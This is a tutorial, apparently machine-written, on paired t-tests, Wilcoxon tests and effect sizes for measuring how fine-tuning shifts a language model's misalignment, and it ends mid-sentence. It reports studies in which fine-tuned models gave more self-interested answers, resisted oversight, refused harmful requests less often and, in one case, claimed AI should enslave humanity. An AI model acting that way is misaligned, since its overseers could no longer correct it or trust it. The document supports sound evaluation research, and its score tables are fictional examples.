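# Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on the same questions: the paired t-test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test and Cohen's d

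## One question set, two models: the paired design

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies use it to turn a general model into, for example, a customer-service agent or a medical assistant. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, even if it is already a finished chatbot. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of the new training data. Kaplan (2026) describes one such case in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions included the claim that AI should enslave humanity.

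Researchers usually look for such shifts by asking both models the same questions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer on one try and an alarming one on the next. Researchers therefore often sample many answers, or completions, per question, and a person or another model labels each one. A model's score on a question is the percentage of its completions that the labeller marks as misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to what the developers intend. The paired difference, D, is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score. A positive D means that the fine-tuned model gave a higher percentage of misaligned answers to that question than the base model did.

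Suppose a researcher has ten questions and samples 100 completions per question from each model. The scores below are fictional.

| Question | Base score (%) | Fine-tuned score (%) | Paired difference D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 28 | 36 | 8 |
| 5 | 36 | 39 | 3 |
| 6 | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| 7 | 52 | 56 | 4 |
| 8 | 60 | 67 | 7 |
| 9 | 68 | 70 | 2 |
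| 10 | 76 | 85 | 9 |
| Mean | 40.0 | 45.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation | 24.22 | 24.39 | 3.03 |

All ten differences are positive, and their mean is 5.5 points. That looks small next to the spread of the base model's scores, which range from 4% on the mildest question to 76% on the most provocative. The differences vary less than they would in real data. With 100 completions per question, random variation in the answers alone would give the differences a standard deviation of about 6 points, twice the 3.03 in the table, even if fine-tuning had raised the true rate on every question by the same amount.

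### What a test works with

The researcher wants to know whether the mean difference of 5.5 points reflects a change in the model or chance in the choice of questions. A test starts by assuming a null hypothesis of no change, meaning that the differences centre on zero across all questions of this kind. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is normally two-sided, so a mean of −5.5 is as extreme as one of +5.5. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

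A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model stayed the same, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that it did, though people often read it that way. A large p-value does not show that the two models behave alike, because ten questions may be too few to reveal a difference.

A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible values for the true mean difference. If its assumptions hold, the procedure behind a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero.

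An effect size describes how large the change is, either in the original units (5.5 points) or relative to a measure of spread. It has to be reported separately from the p-value because, with enough questions, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. It depends on how many differences there are and how much they vary. Kaplan tested models for self-interested answers with 30 groups of reworded questions. Where the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, the design had 80% power to detect a shift of roughly 3 points. In settings where answers varied more, the same 30 groups had 80% power only for shifts of about 6.5 to 11 points.

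Tests are also either parametric or nonparametric. A parametric test assumes that the data follow a distribution of a known shape, usually the normal bell curve, and estimates its parameters, such as the mean and spread. A nonparametric test avoids assuming a shape, often by replacing the values with their ranks, but it still makes other assumptions, such as independence between questions. The evaluation framework *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) defaults to the paired t-test for continuous, roughly normal scores on more than 30 examples, and to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for scores that are ordinal or clearly not normal.

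The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test are the two tests most often reported for a before-and-after comparison. The paired t-test is parametric and checks whether the mean difference is further from zero than the variation between questions would explain. The Wilcoxon test is nonparametric. It ranks the differences by absolute size and checks whether the rank totals for the positive and negative differences are further apart than chance would explain. Cohen's d is an effect size, not a test. It is the mean difference divided by a standard deviation, which can be that of the scores or that of the differences. In the example, the standard deviation of the scores is about eight times that of the differences, so dividing by the latter makes d about eight times as large.

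### What pairing buys

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to explain pairing. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second model may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. The same ten-point gap would be stronger evidence that the second model is better if both had taken the same exam.

The algebra is short. Write s_b and s_f for the standard deviations of the base and fine-tuned scores across questions, r for the correlation between the two sets of scores, and n for the number of questions. The variance of the mean difference is then

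Var(mean D) = (s_b² + s_f² − 2 r s_b s_f) / n

An unpaired analysis treats the two columns as though each model had answered a separate list of questions, so it leaves out the last term. In the example, that gives (586.7 + 594.9)/10 = 118.2. The square root, 10.87, is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Dividing the mean difference by the standard error gives a t of 0.51 and a p-value of about 0.6, so the difference is not statistically significant in this analysis.

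The paired analysis keeps the last term. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9923, because questions that provoke the base model tend to provoke the fine-tuned one too, and the term comes to about 1,172.4. Subtracting it leaves 9.17, the variance of the D column. Dividing that by the ten questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.96, so t is 5.74 and the p-value is below 0.001. Pairing doesn't change the mean difference. It removes only the variation between mild and provocative questions, which has no bearing on whether fine-tuning changed the model. An unpaired study would need about 129 times as many questions to reach the same standard error.

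Real correlations are lower, and the benefit drops off quickly as they fall. Keeping the means and standard deviations of the two score columns fixed and changing only r gives:

| Correlation r | Standard error of the mean difference | t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 10.87 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 7.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 1.60 |
| 0.992 (the example) | 0.96 | 5.74 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' scores, a mean rise of 5.5 points on ten questions would not be statistically significant. A negative correlation would make the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, but this is unlikely for a model and its fine-tuned version.

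### Miller's argument and what came after it

Paired tests are old, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) did much to establish them in current model evaluation. The paper proposes treating the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. Each score is then the model's average score on that question plus random noise from the particular answer it gave. The noise in one model's scores is independent of the noise in the other's, so pairing makes the comparison more precise only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models.

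Miller calculated the gain for two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9 (each divided by n), a cut of one third that requires no new data. He recommended basing inference on the question-level differences and reporting the difference between two models with its standard error, its confidence interval and the correlation between their scores. He illustrated the format with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, whose scores have correlations between 0.37 and 0.64. Counting wins would favor Dreadnought, which leads on two of the three benchmarks, but the only confidence interval that excludes zero is for Galleon's 2.5-point lead in mathematics (1.2 to 3.8 points).

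Miller calculates that, under the same assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 969 independent questions. By the same formula, ten questions would reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. The ten-question example can detect much smaller differences because its per-question differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, while Miller's assumptions imply 33.

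Miller supplied formulas and illustrative numbers, and later authors measured the gain on real models. Wang calculated how far apart two models' scores must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for p to fall below 0.05. If one model has 50% accuracy, the other must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated completions as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and it remains unclear whether misalignment scores behave the same way.

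In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The ratio closely followed the textbook value of 1/(1 − r). A ratio of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 that Miller assumed.

Pairing does not always change the result, however. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Paired and unpaired tests each found significant differences in five of the fifteen possible pairs. Correcting for the number of comparisons reduced this to three. Comparing one base model with several fine-tunes also involves multiple tests, which raise the chance of a false finding. In a simulation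 with four equally good models, uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false finding in 19% of runs, compared with 5% for a single test.

The sharpest criticism concerns small samples. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations in which they knew the true answer and found such intervals too narrow on small question sets, including in paired comparisons. For a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time. They simulated one right-or-wrong answer per question, which is much coarser than a percentage over 100 completions, so intervals in the example may also be too narrow, but not necessarily by the same amount. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust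 the Results*, favours within-question differences and nonparametric methods for small evaluations, and built software that reports no statistics below 15 items and so would give none for the ten-question example.

Adoption of these methods has been uneven. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a shared code library that includes both of Miller's analyses, paired and unpaired. Yet Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Kaplan recently used the paired design to study misalignment. He fine-tuned one copy of a model on subtly harmful medical advice and another on correct advice, then paired their answers question by question. On questions about self-interest, the copy trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer 12 percentage points less often, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17.

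### Which questions, and which model

A significant result on ten questions is meant to generalize to similar questions that weren't asked. In its summary of a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The paired tests address generalized accuracy. If a researcher cared only about these ten questions, the choice of questions would add no uncertainty to the gap between the two models. Kotawala remarks that there would then be no hypothesis to test, since the gap would be a fixed quantity. This is slightly too strong for sampled completions, because randomness in the answers would still add noise to the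 scores.

Researchers write evaluation questions rather than drawing them at random from a population of similar questions, as the mathematics assumes, so a result applies only to about the range of questions they wrote. Ten questions on medical advice support a conclusion about medical advice, and ten variations on a single scenario support an even narrower one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that generates many versions of each template. With 100 different templates, a model's average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten templates and ten versions of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, because most of the problems repeated information that the others already provided.

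The result also applies only to the one fine-tuned model that produced the answers. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so a second run on the same data would produce a different model with its own ten differences. The n of 10 is the number of questions, and the test doesn't measure how much training runs differ from one another. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, the number that sets this randomness. Significant differences between seeds appeared more often than chance alone would produce on one question-answering benchmark, and less often on another. The t of 5.74 is therefore strong evidence that this fine-tuned model gives more misaligned answers than its base on questions like these ten, but only further training runs can show whether training on the same data again would have the same effect.

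## Turning model outputs into paired differences

A paired test uses a single column of differences and treats each one as independent evidence. Several decisions determine what goes into that column, and a bad one can make the p-value worthless even if the later arithmetic is right.

### One difference per question

With ten questions and 100 completions of each, n is 10, even though each model has given 1,000 answers. The question is the unit of analysis, which means the test treats the differences between the two models on each question as independent. Completions of the same question resemble each other, because a question that gets one misaligned answer usually gets more. Miller points out that a standard error pooled over all the answers is therefore invalid, since it assumes that they are independent. Counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many things is known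 as false replication.

Suppose the fine-tuned model in the ten-question example had differed from the base model only on question 5, rising from 36% to 91%. The mean difference would still be 5.5 points. A pooled test compares 400 misaligned answers in 1,000 with 455 in 1,000, which gives a p-value of about 0.013. A paired test on the ten differences, nine zeros and a 55, gives a t of exactly 1 and a p-value of 0.34. The paired result is more sensible, because a change on one question in ten is weak evidence about questions outside the test set. With 1,000 completions per question at the same rates, the pooled p-value would fall far below 0.001, while the paired one would stay at 0.34.

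Pooling can also hide a change. In the original table, all ten questions got worse. The totals are the same, so the pooled p-value is also 0.013, but the paired test gives a p-value below 0.001.

Kaplan applies this point to the eight-question evaluation that Betley and colleagues used. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, but eight questions provide only eight independent units, however many replies the researcher samples.

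### What extra completions can buy

More completions still help, up to a limit. Wang splits the noise in an evaluation into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of questions: fine-tuning may change the model more on some questions than on others, so another set of ten would give another mean. Prediction noise comes from the sampled answers. If K is the number of completions per question from each model, then

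Var(mean D) = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

Extra completions shrink only the second term, while extra questions shrink both. In the ten-question example, the prediction variance for a single completion from each model is about 3,816, the square of 61.8 points. If the true effect of fine-tuning varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the mean difference would be:

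| Questions | Completions per question | Completions per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 completions per question takes ten times as much compute and hardly improves the estimate. Spreading the original 1,000 completions over 100 questions instead of 10 cuts the standard error by about 40%, provided the researcher can write 90 more questions that are really different.

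A real evaluation's place in this table depends on whether prediction noise or data noise is larger. Wang found that prediction noise usually is. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Another comparison used 500 programming tasks and two training runs that started from the same model, and there the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per task in that comparison would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

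A fine-tune that makes a model much worse on a few questions and leaves the rest unchanged would have far more data noise than these tests of correctness. To check, a researcher can estimate the data variance by dividing the prediction variance by K and subtracting the result from the variance of the D column. In Wang's test with five completions per question, leaving out the subtraction made the estimate wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The subtraction is only for planning. A significance test should use the full spread of the D column, because data noise and prediction noise both make the mean uncertain.

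Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can reduce prediction noise without reducing the total noise. On a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that using a temperature of 0.2 instead of 0.8 reduced the variance among answers to the same question but increased the variance between questions, leaving the total about the same. Miller gives a theoretical case in which a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions, because the model is always right on questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always wrong on those it used to get right 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour under study, so Miller advises against it unless the low temperature is itself of interest.

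Sampling many completions per question can also make a trivial change statistically significant. In an example of Wang's, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, and enough sampling will make that difference significant. Cohen's d also rises with the number of completions per question, K, when it uses the standard deviation of the differences, because that standard deviation shrinks.

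### Paraphrases count as one question

Researchers often reword a question several times so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. Six wordings of the same question are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. The simplest remedy is to average the differences over the wordings and enter one number per question, so that ten questions with six wordings each give n = 10.

The cost of ignoring this depends on how alike the differences within a group are. Kotawala uses the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the number of questions a study needs:

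design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average group size and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar the paired differences within a group are. With six wordings per question and an ICC of 0.4, the design effect is 3, so 60 reworded questions give as much information as 20 independent ones. In large groups, even a tiny correlation matters. Kotawala grouped the questions of a general-knowledge benchmark by subject, with about 859 per group, and compared nine pairs of neighbouring models near the top of the ranking. The median ICC was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because most of the gap between the two models came from particular subjects.

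Miller reports similar problems with single models' scores. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. On mathematics problems translated into several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Miller's formula for clustered paired differences sums the products of all pairs of deviations within each group. When the groups are equal in size, it gives almost the same standard error as averaging each group first. Averaging first is simpler. It is also slightly more cautious, because the formula's standard error is about 5% smaller with ten groups.

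How to group the questions depends on what the study is about, so no formula can identify the groups. For example, ten questions that ask whether the model would accept being switched off, each in a different setting, might count as ten units in a study of shutdown but as one in a study of misalignment in general.

### Missing and unusable answers

Some completions are empty, garbled or impossible to label. If either model has no usable score on a question, the researcher should drop that question for both. Suppose the fine-tuned model's score on question 10 were missing. Averaging each model's remaining scores would compare a base mean of 40.0 over ten questions with a fine-tuned mean of 41.1 over nine, a difference of 1.1 points. If the base score were missing instead, the difference would be 9.5. Dropping the pair gives 5.1 in both cases. The researcher could instead fill in a value for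 D. Setting it to zero, which assumes nothing changed on that question, gives a mean of 4.6. A report should give the number of incomplete pairs and the results from both dropping them and filling them in.

More often, only some of a question's completions are unusable, and the danger is that fine-tuning affects how many. One of the models in Kaplan's study reasons in writing before it answers, and the total length of its reply is limited. The base model almost never hit that limit. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, the model hit it at least once on 30% of the questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40%. Kaplan discarded the replies that hit the limit and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change, because the longest reasoning tended to lead to worse answers.

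Unusable completions can make a large difference to the score. If 20 of a model's 100 completions are unusable and 14 of the other 80 are misaligned, the score on the usable completions is 17.5%. The score would be 14% if all the unusable completions were counted as harmless and 34% if all were counted as misaligned. If the base model scored 4% with no unusable completions, D could be anywhere from 10 to 30 points.

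The researcher needs to decide how to treat refusals before seeing the results. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon is an aligned answer, so treating it as missing would discard the behaviour under study. Replies that misunderstand the question are harder to classify. Kaplan first scored them like any others, then repeated the analysis without them, which removed between 24% and 30% of the paired replies for one model. The large effects remained, but three small ones did not, including a 5-point improvement after fine-tuning on correct advice, which fell to 2.5 points with an interval that included zero.

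### Choosing the reference

The base model is the right reference for a company that wants to know whether its new model behaves worse than the old one. Comparing the two cannot show whether the content of the training data caused a difference, because fine-tuning on harmless data also alters behaviour.

Kaplan's main reference was therefore a benign fine-tune, the same model trained on correct answers to the same medical questions, with the same number of examples and the same settings. Training on correct advice alone lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and another's, with its reasoning switched off, by 31 points. Comparing against the unmodified models would have attributed these drops to the harmful advice. On questions about self-interest, the benign fine-tunes were not statistically significantly less aligned than the original models.

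When the reference is a benign fine-tune, D becomes the score after training on the suspect data minus the score after training on the harmless data, and the tests work the same way. The extra training run is worthwhile when the question is about the data, but the two datasets have to match closely. Kaplan's second topic was financial advice, where only the risky answers were available, so another model wrote the prudent ones. He matched them for length and tone, but differences in style may remain. Including the unmodified model as well requires only more sampling, and it shows how far fine-tuning itself moved the scores, which later helps in judging whether a change is large.

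### Comparing the base model with itself

A null comparison runs the base model twice on the same questions and treats the second run as though it came from a fine-tuned model. Both runs are draws from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero however biased the judge is, and any measured difference is noise. Kaplan introduced this check in an earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), about techniques that make models cheaper to run. Over 220 prompts, the measured difference was −0.05 points on the judge's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

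If the base model were run twice on the ten questions in the example, the mean difference between the runs would be within about 3.8 points of zero 95% of the time. The observed mean difference of 5.5 points is outside that range, but by less than the t of 5.74 implies, because the differences in the table vary unrealistically little.

A null comparison, in which a model is compared with itself, can expose mistakes in the pipeline, such as a changed prompt or mislabelled files. It cannot replace the standard error of the real comparison. The true difference is zero on every question, so the choice of questions adds no noise, and the comparison measures only what Wang calls prediction noise. It also misses differences in how the two models are run. Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so both models should run on the same server.

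### When the judge's errors cancel

Another language model, the judge, usually labels the completions, and it makes mistakes. Kaplan argues that the judge does not have to be perfect, or more capable than the model being tested, because errors that are the same before and after fine-tuning cancel in the difference. For example, if the judge adds 5 points to every score, D does not change.

With yes-or-no labels the cancellation is only partial. Write s for the share of misaligned answers that the judge catches and f for the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If both stay the same,

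measured D = (s − f) × true D

A constant error rate makes real changes look smaller, but it does not create false findings, because a true difference of zero still produces a measured difference of zero on average. The judge that Kaplan used for medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and flagged none of the correct ones. With that judge, a measured rise of 5.5 points would mean a true rise of about 7.1 points.

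Cancellation fails if fine-tuning changes s or f. A fine-tuned model may write longer, blunter or more casual answers, and the judge may react to the style. Suppose 40% of answers are misaligned both before and after fine-tuning, but the new style raises the judge's false alarms from 2% to 8% of acceptable answers. The measured score rises by 3.6 points with no change in alignment. A null comparison would not detect this, because both of its runs have the same style.

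Arawjo tested how often such shifts lead to false findings by simulating biased judges in comparisons where the true difference was zero. An uncorrected paired t-test gave a significant result in 15% of them, instead of the intended 5%. The rate was 79% on real judges' scores, but there Arawjo deliberately used a different judge for each group, which nobody would do in a before-and-after study.

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting its inter-rater agreement, which measures how closely its labels match people's. Arawjo found that on ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest at an agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers call "almost perfect", and returned to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because an erratic judge adds so much noise that the test rarely detects anything, including the judge's own bias, whereas a consistent judge adds so little that even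 a small bias can produce a significant result. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement did lower the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81. Averaging many completions per question should make this worse, since it removes the judge's random errors and leaves the bias.

Bias can also hide a real effect. In another of Arawjo's simulations, a change to a system's instructions made its feedback better and shorter, but the judge favoured long answers. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25, yet the judge's scores fell by 0.08 points, even though its agreement with human labels was 0.83.

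Arawjo concludes that nobody should run tests on raw judge scores. Kaplan ran such tests, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Constant bias also cancels in Arawjo's simulations, and both arguments depend on whether fine-tuning changed the judge's errors. Kaplan's check of his judge can't establish whether it did, because it covered only 60 replies, picked to include every kind of answer, which is too few to estimate separate error rates for each model. A shift in style is unlikely to explain his largest effects, of 30 or 40 points, but it could explain a 5-point effect.

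Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the questions for both models, and the researcher calculates how far the judge's differences are from the human ones on that subset, then uses the result to correct the judge's mean difference. The confidence interval widens to allow for the small number of human labels. In the feedback example, 15 human-labelled items were enough to recover a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items, and the accompanying evalstats software applies the correction only to sets of 50 items or more.

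With ten questions, a researcher can still hand-label a random sample of completions from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the judge's error rates on the two samples. This reveals only large shifts, because with 100 acceptable answers from each model and a false-alarm rate near 5%, the difference between the two false-alarm rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

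### Kaplan's drift study as a model design

Kaplan's study combines most of these steps. His small pilot covered seven kinds of behaviour. The combined score showed no clear change after harmful fine-tuning, because averaging over unlike questions hid increases of about 18 points in self-interested answers and about 16 in resistance to oversight. He then wrote new questions for those two behaviours, since reusing the questions that had revealed the increases would have exaggerated their size. The 12-point estimate for self-interest comes from these new questions.

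The main study had 30 basic questions, or stems, on self-interest and 30 on accepting oversight. Each stem had six paraphrases, and every version of a model answered each paraphrase twice, giving 360 replies per behaviour. But Kaplan treated the stem as the unit and calculated his intervals by resampling whole stems. Such bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow with 30 units, according to Arawjo's simulations. A third set had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases.

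He fine-tuned two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions, and he varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The table shows the percentage-point drop in aligned answers on self-interest relative to the benign fine-tune, so a positive number means a worse model. Hedged answers count as not aligned.

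| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, and its measured internal activity shifted in a similarly steady way. When 75% of the answers were harmful, about 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid most of the change. The base and fine-tuned models therefore need to be run with the same reasoning setting, and a result holds only for that setting.

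The null comparisons came out as expected. Across 40 model versions, two runs of the same version differed by an average of 0.6 points on self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero for one version on oversight and for none on harmful requests.

Kaplan also repeated three training runs with a different random seed. With 100% harmful data and reasoning on, Qwen fell 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other, and Llama fell 30.6 and 25.3. The pairs agree within their intervals, but two runs give only a rough idea of how much training varies, and the other mixtures had only one run each.

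The judge's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variation between single replies, and the models' randomness for most of the rest. Kaplan still recommends adding stems rather than completions, and his design effects support this where the changes were large. For Qwen at 100% with reasoning off, the design effect was 3, so most of the uncertainty in the mean came from variation that replies to the same stem share, which extra completions cannot remove. At 75% with reasoning on, the design effect was 0.9, and extra completions would have helped about as much as extra stems.

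For each comparison, Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the design would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. Halving it takes four times as many stems. Where the model's answers varied most, detecting a 5-point change would have taken 50 to 140 stems instead of 30. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

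When he found no significant change, he reported an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For Qwen at 75% with reasoning on, the interval ran from an improvement of 0.9 points to a worsening of 2.9, so the bound was 2.9 points. That is good evidence against a change of 5 points, his reference size, although he did not set it before taking the measurements. The result at 25% with reasoning off was also not significant, but the bound was 9.2 points, so a substantial change could have gone undetected.

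## The paired t-test

The paired t-test compares the mean difference with its standard error:

t = mean(D) / (s_D / √n)

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the n differences. For the ten-question example, the steps are:

1. Average the differences: 55 / 10 = 5.5 points.
2. Subtract 5.5 from each difference, square the results and add them up, which gives 82.5. Divide by n − 1 = 9 and take the square root to get s_D = 3.03 points.
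3. Divide s_D by √10 to get the standard error, 0.96 points (0.957 before rounding).
4. Divide 5.5 by the standard error to get t = 5.74.
5. Look up 5.74 in the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value is about 0.0003.

The degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. There are nine rather than ten because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so any nine of them determine the tenth.

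The 95% confidence interval uses the same mean difference and standard error. With 9 degrees of freedom, t falls between −2.262 and 2.262 in 95% of studies if the true mean difference is zero, so the interval is 5.5 ± 2.262 × 0.957, or about 3.3 to 7.7 points. Dividing t by √n gives d_z, a version of Cohen's d.

If the differences had a more realistic standard deviation of 6.2 points, the same mean of 5.5 would give a t of 2.81, a p-value of 0.02 and an interval from 1.1 to 9.9 points. The result would still be significant, but the true change could be anything from trivial to large.

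### Where the t distribution comes from

William Sealy Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, had to draw conclusions from short series of experiments. Guinness let its staff publish only under pseudonyms, so he wrote as "Student", as Zabell (2008) recounts in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*. The problem he faced was that a researcher has to estimate the true standard deviation of the differences from the same few numbers as the mean. Sometimes the estimate is much too small by chance, which makes t too large. Extreme values of t are therefore more common than under a normal distribution.

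Student's *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908) calculated how much more common large deviations are in small samples than the normal curve predicts. For one large deviation in a sample of ten, the normal curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 when the real odds were about 550 to 1, and Student warned of "a false feeling of security". In the ten-question example, the normal curve would give a p-value of about 0.00000001 instead of 0.0003.

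The correction matters most in small samples. The table shows how large t must be for p to fall below 0.05, and how often using the normal curve's 1.96 instead would give a false positive when the differences are normally distributed.

| Questions | Required t | False positives if 1.96 is the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 8.2% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 6.0% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3% |

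Student's first worked example has the same design as comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Ten patients each took two sleep drugs, and the second gave them an average of 1.58 hours more sleep than the first. In modern notation, t is 4.06 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. Student noticed that the differences varied less than the results for either drug, and attributed this to patients responding similarly to both.

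### What has to be normal

The test assumes that the differences are independent and normally distributed. The scores themselves can have any distribution. In the example, the base scores are spread evenly from 4% to 76%, so they are not normally distributed, but the test uses them only to compute D.

Normality makes the sample mean follow a normal curve, determines how much the estimated variance fluctuates from sample to sample, and makes the sample mean and estimated variance independent. As n grows, the central limit theorem makes the sample mean approximately normal even if the data are not. The estimated variance also settles close to its true value, so its exact distribution and its independence from the mean stop mattering. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* reports simulations with two separate groups of 1,000 and skewed data, in which the t-test's false-positive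 rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

Ten questions are too few for this, and averaging 100 completions per question does not solve the problem. Averaging makes the random variation in each score roughly bell-shaped, unless the rate of misaligned answers is close to 0% or 100%, but it does not affect the distribution of true changes across questions. If fine-tuning makes a model much worse on a few questions and slightly better on the rest, sampling more completions will only show that lopsided pattern more clearly.

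Unequal noise is less of a concern. With 100 completions from each model, random variation gives D a standard deviation of about 7 points on a question where both models' true rate is 50%, and about 2 points where it is 2%. Zabell points out the same flaw in the sleep data, where each patient's figure was the average of three to six measurements. But Bakirov and Székely proved in 2005 that, in small samples, the test at the 5% level does not produce extra false positives when the differences are normal with unequal spreads. Unequal spreads can still reduce the test's power.

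Student expected the test to tolerate most departures from normality. Before he had solved the problem mathematically, he wrote the body measurements of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffled them and dealt out 750 samples of four. The results matched his curve well, but heights and finger lengths are close to normal, so the exercise could not reveal much about skewed data.

The statistician Ronald Fisher later checked the t-test on 15 pairs of Charles Darwin's plants, as Zabell describes. Fisher compared the observed total difference with the totals from reversing the signs of the 15 differences in every possible way, a method that does not assume that the differences follow a normal curve. This gave a p-value of 0.053, compared with 0.050 from the t-test.

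### Skewed differences

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation, so it is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long right tail. Differences in misalignment scores can easily be positively skewed. If the base model gives misaligned answers to a question 1% of the time, fine-tuning can lower that score by at most 1 percentage point but could raise it by 99.

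With positive skew, the mean and the standard deviation rise and fall together. A sample that includes a question from the long tail has a high mean and a high standard deviation, which holds t down. If the sample misses the tail, both are low, which makes t strongly negative. Student knew about the first effect and hoped it would protect the test, but it limits t only on the positive side.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives an approximation for the damage. If γ is the skewness, t* the required t and φ the height of the standard normal curve, the false-positive rate in one tail rises, and in the other falls, by about

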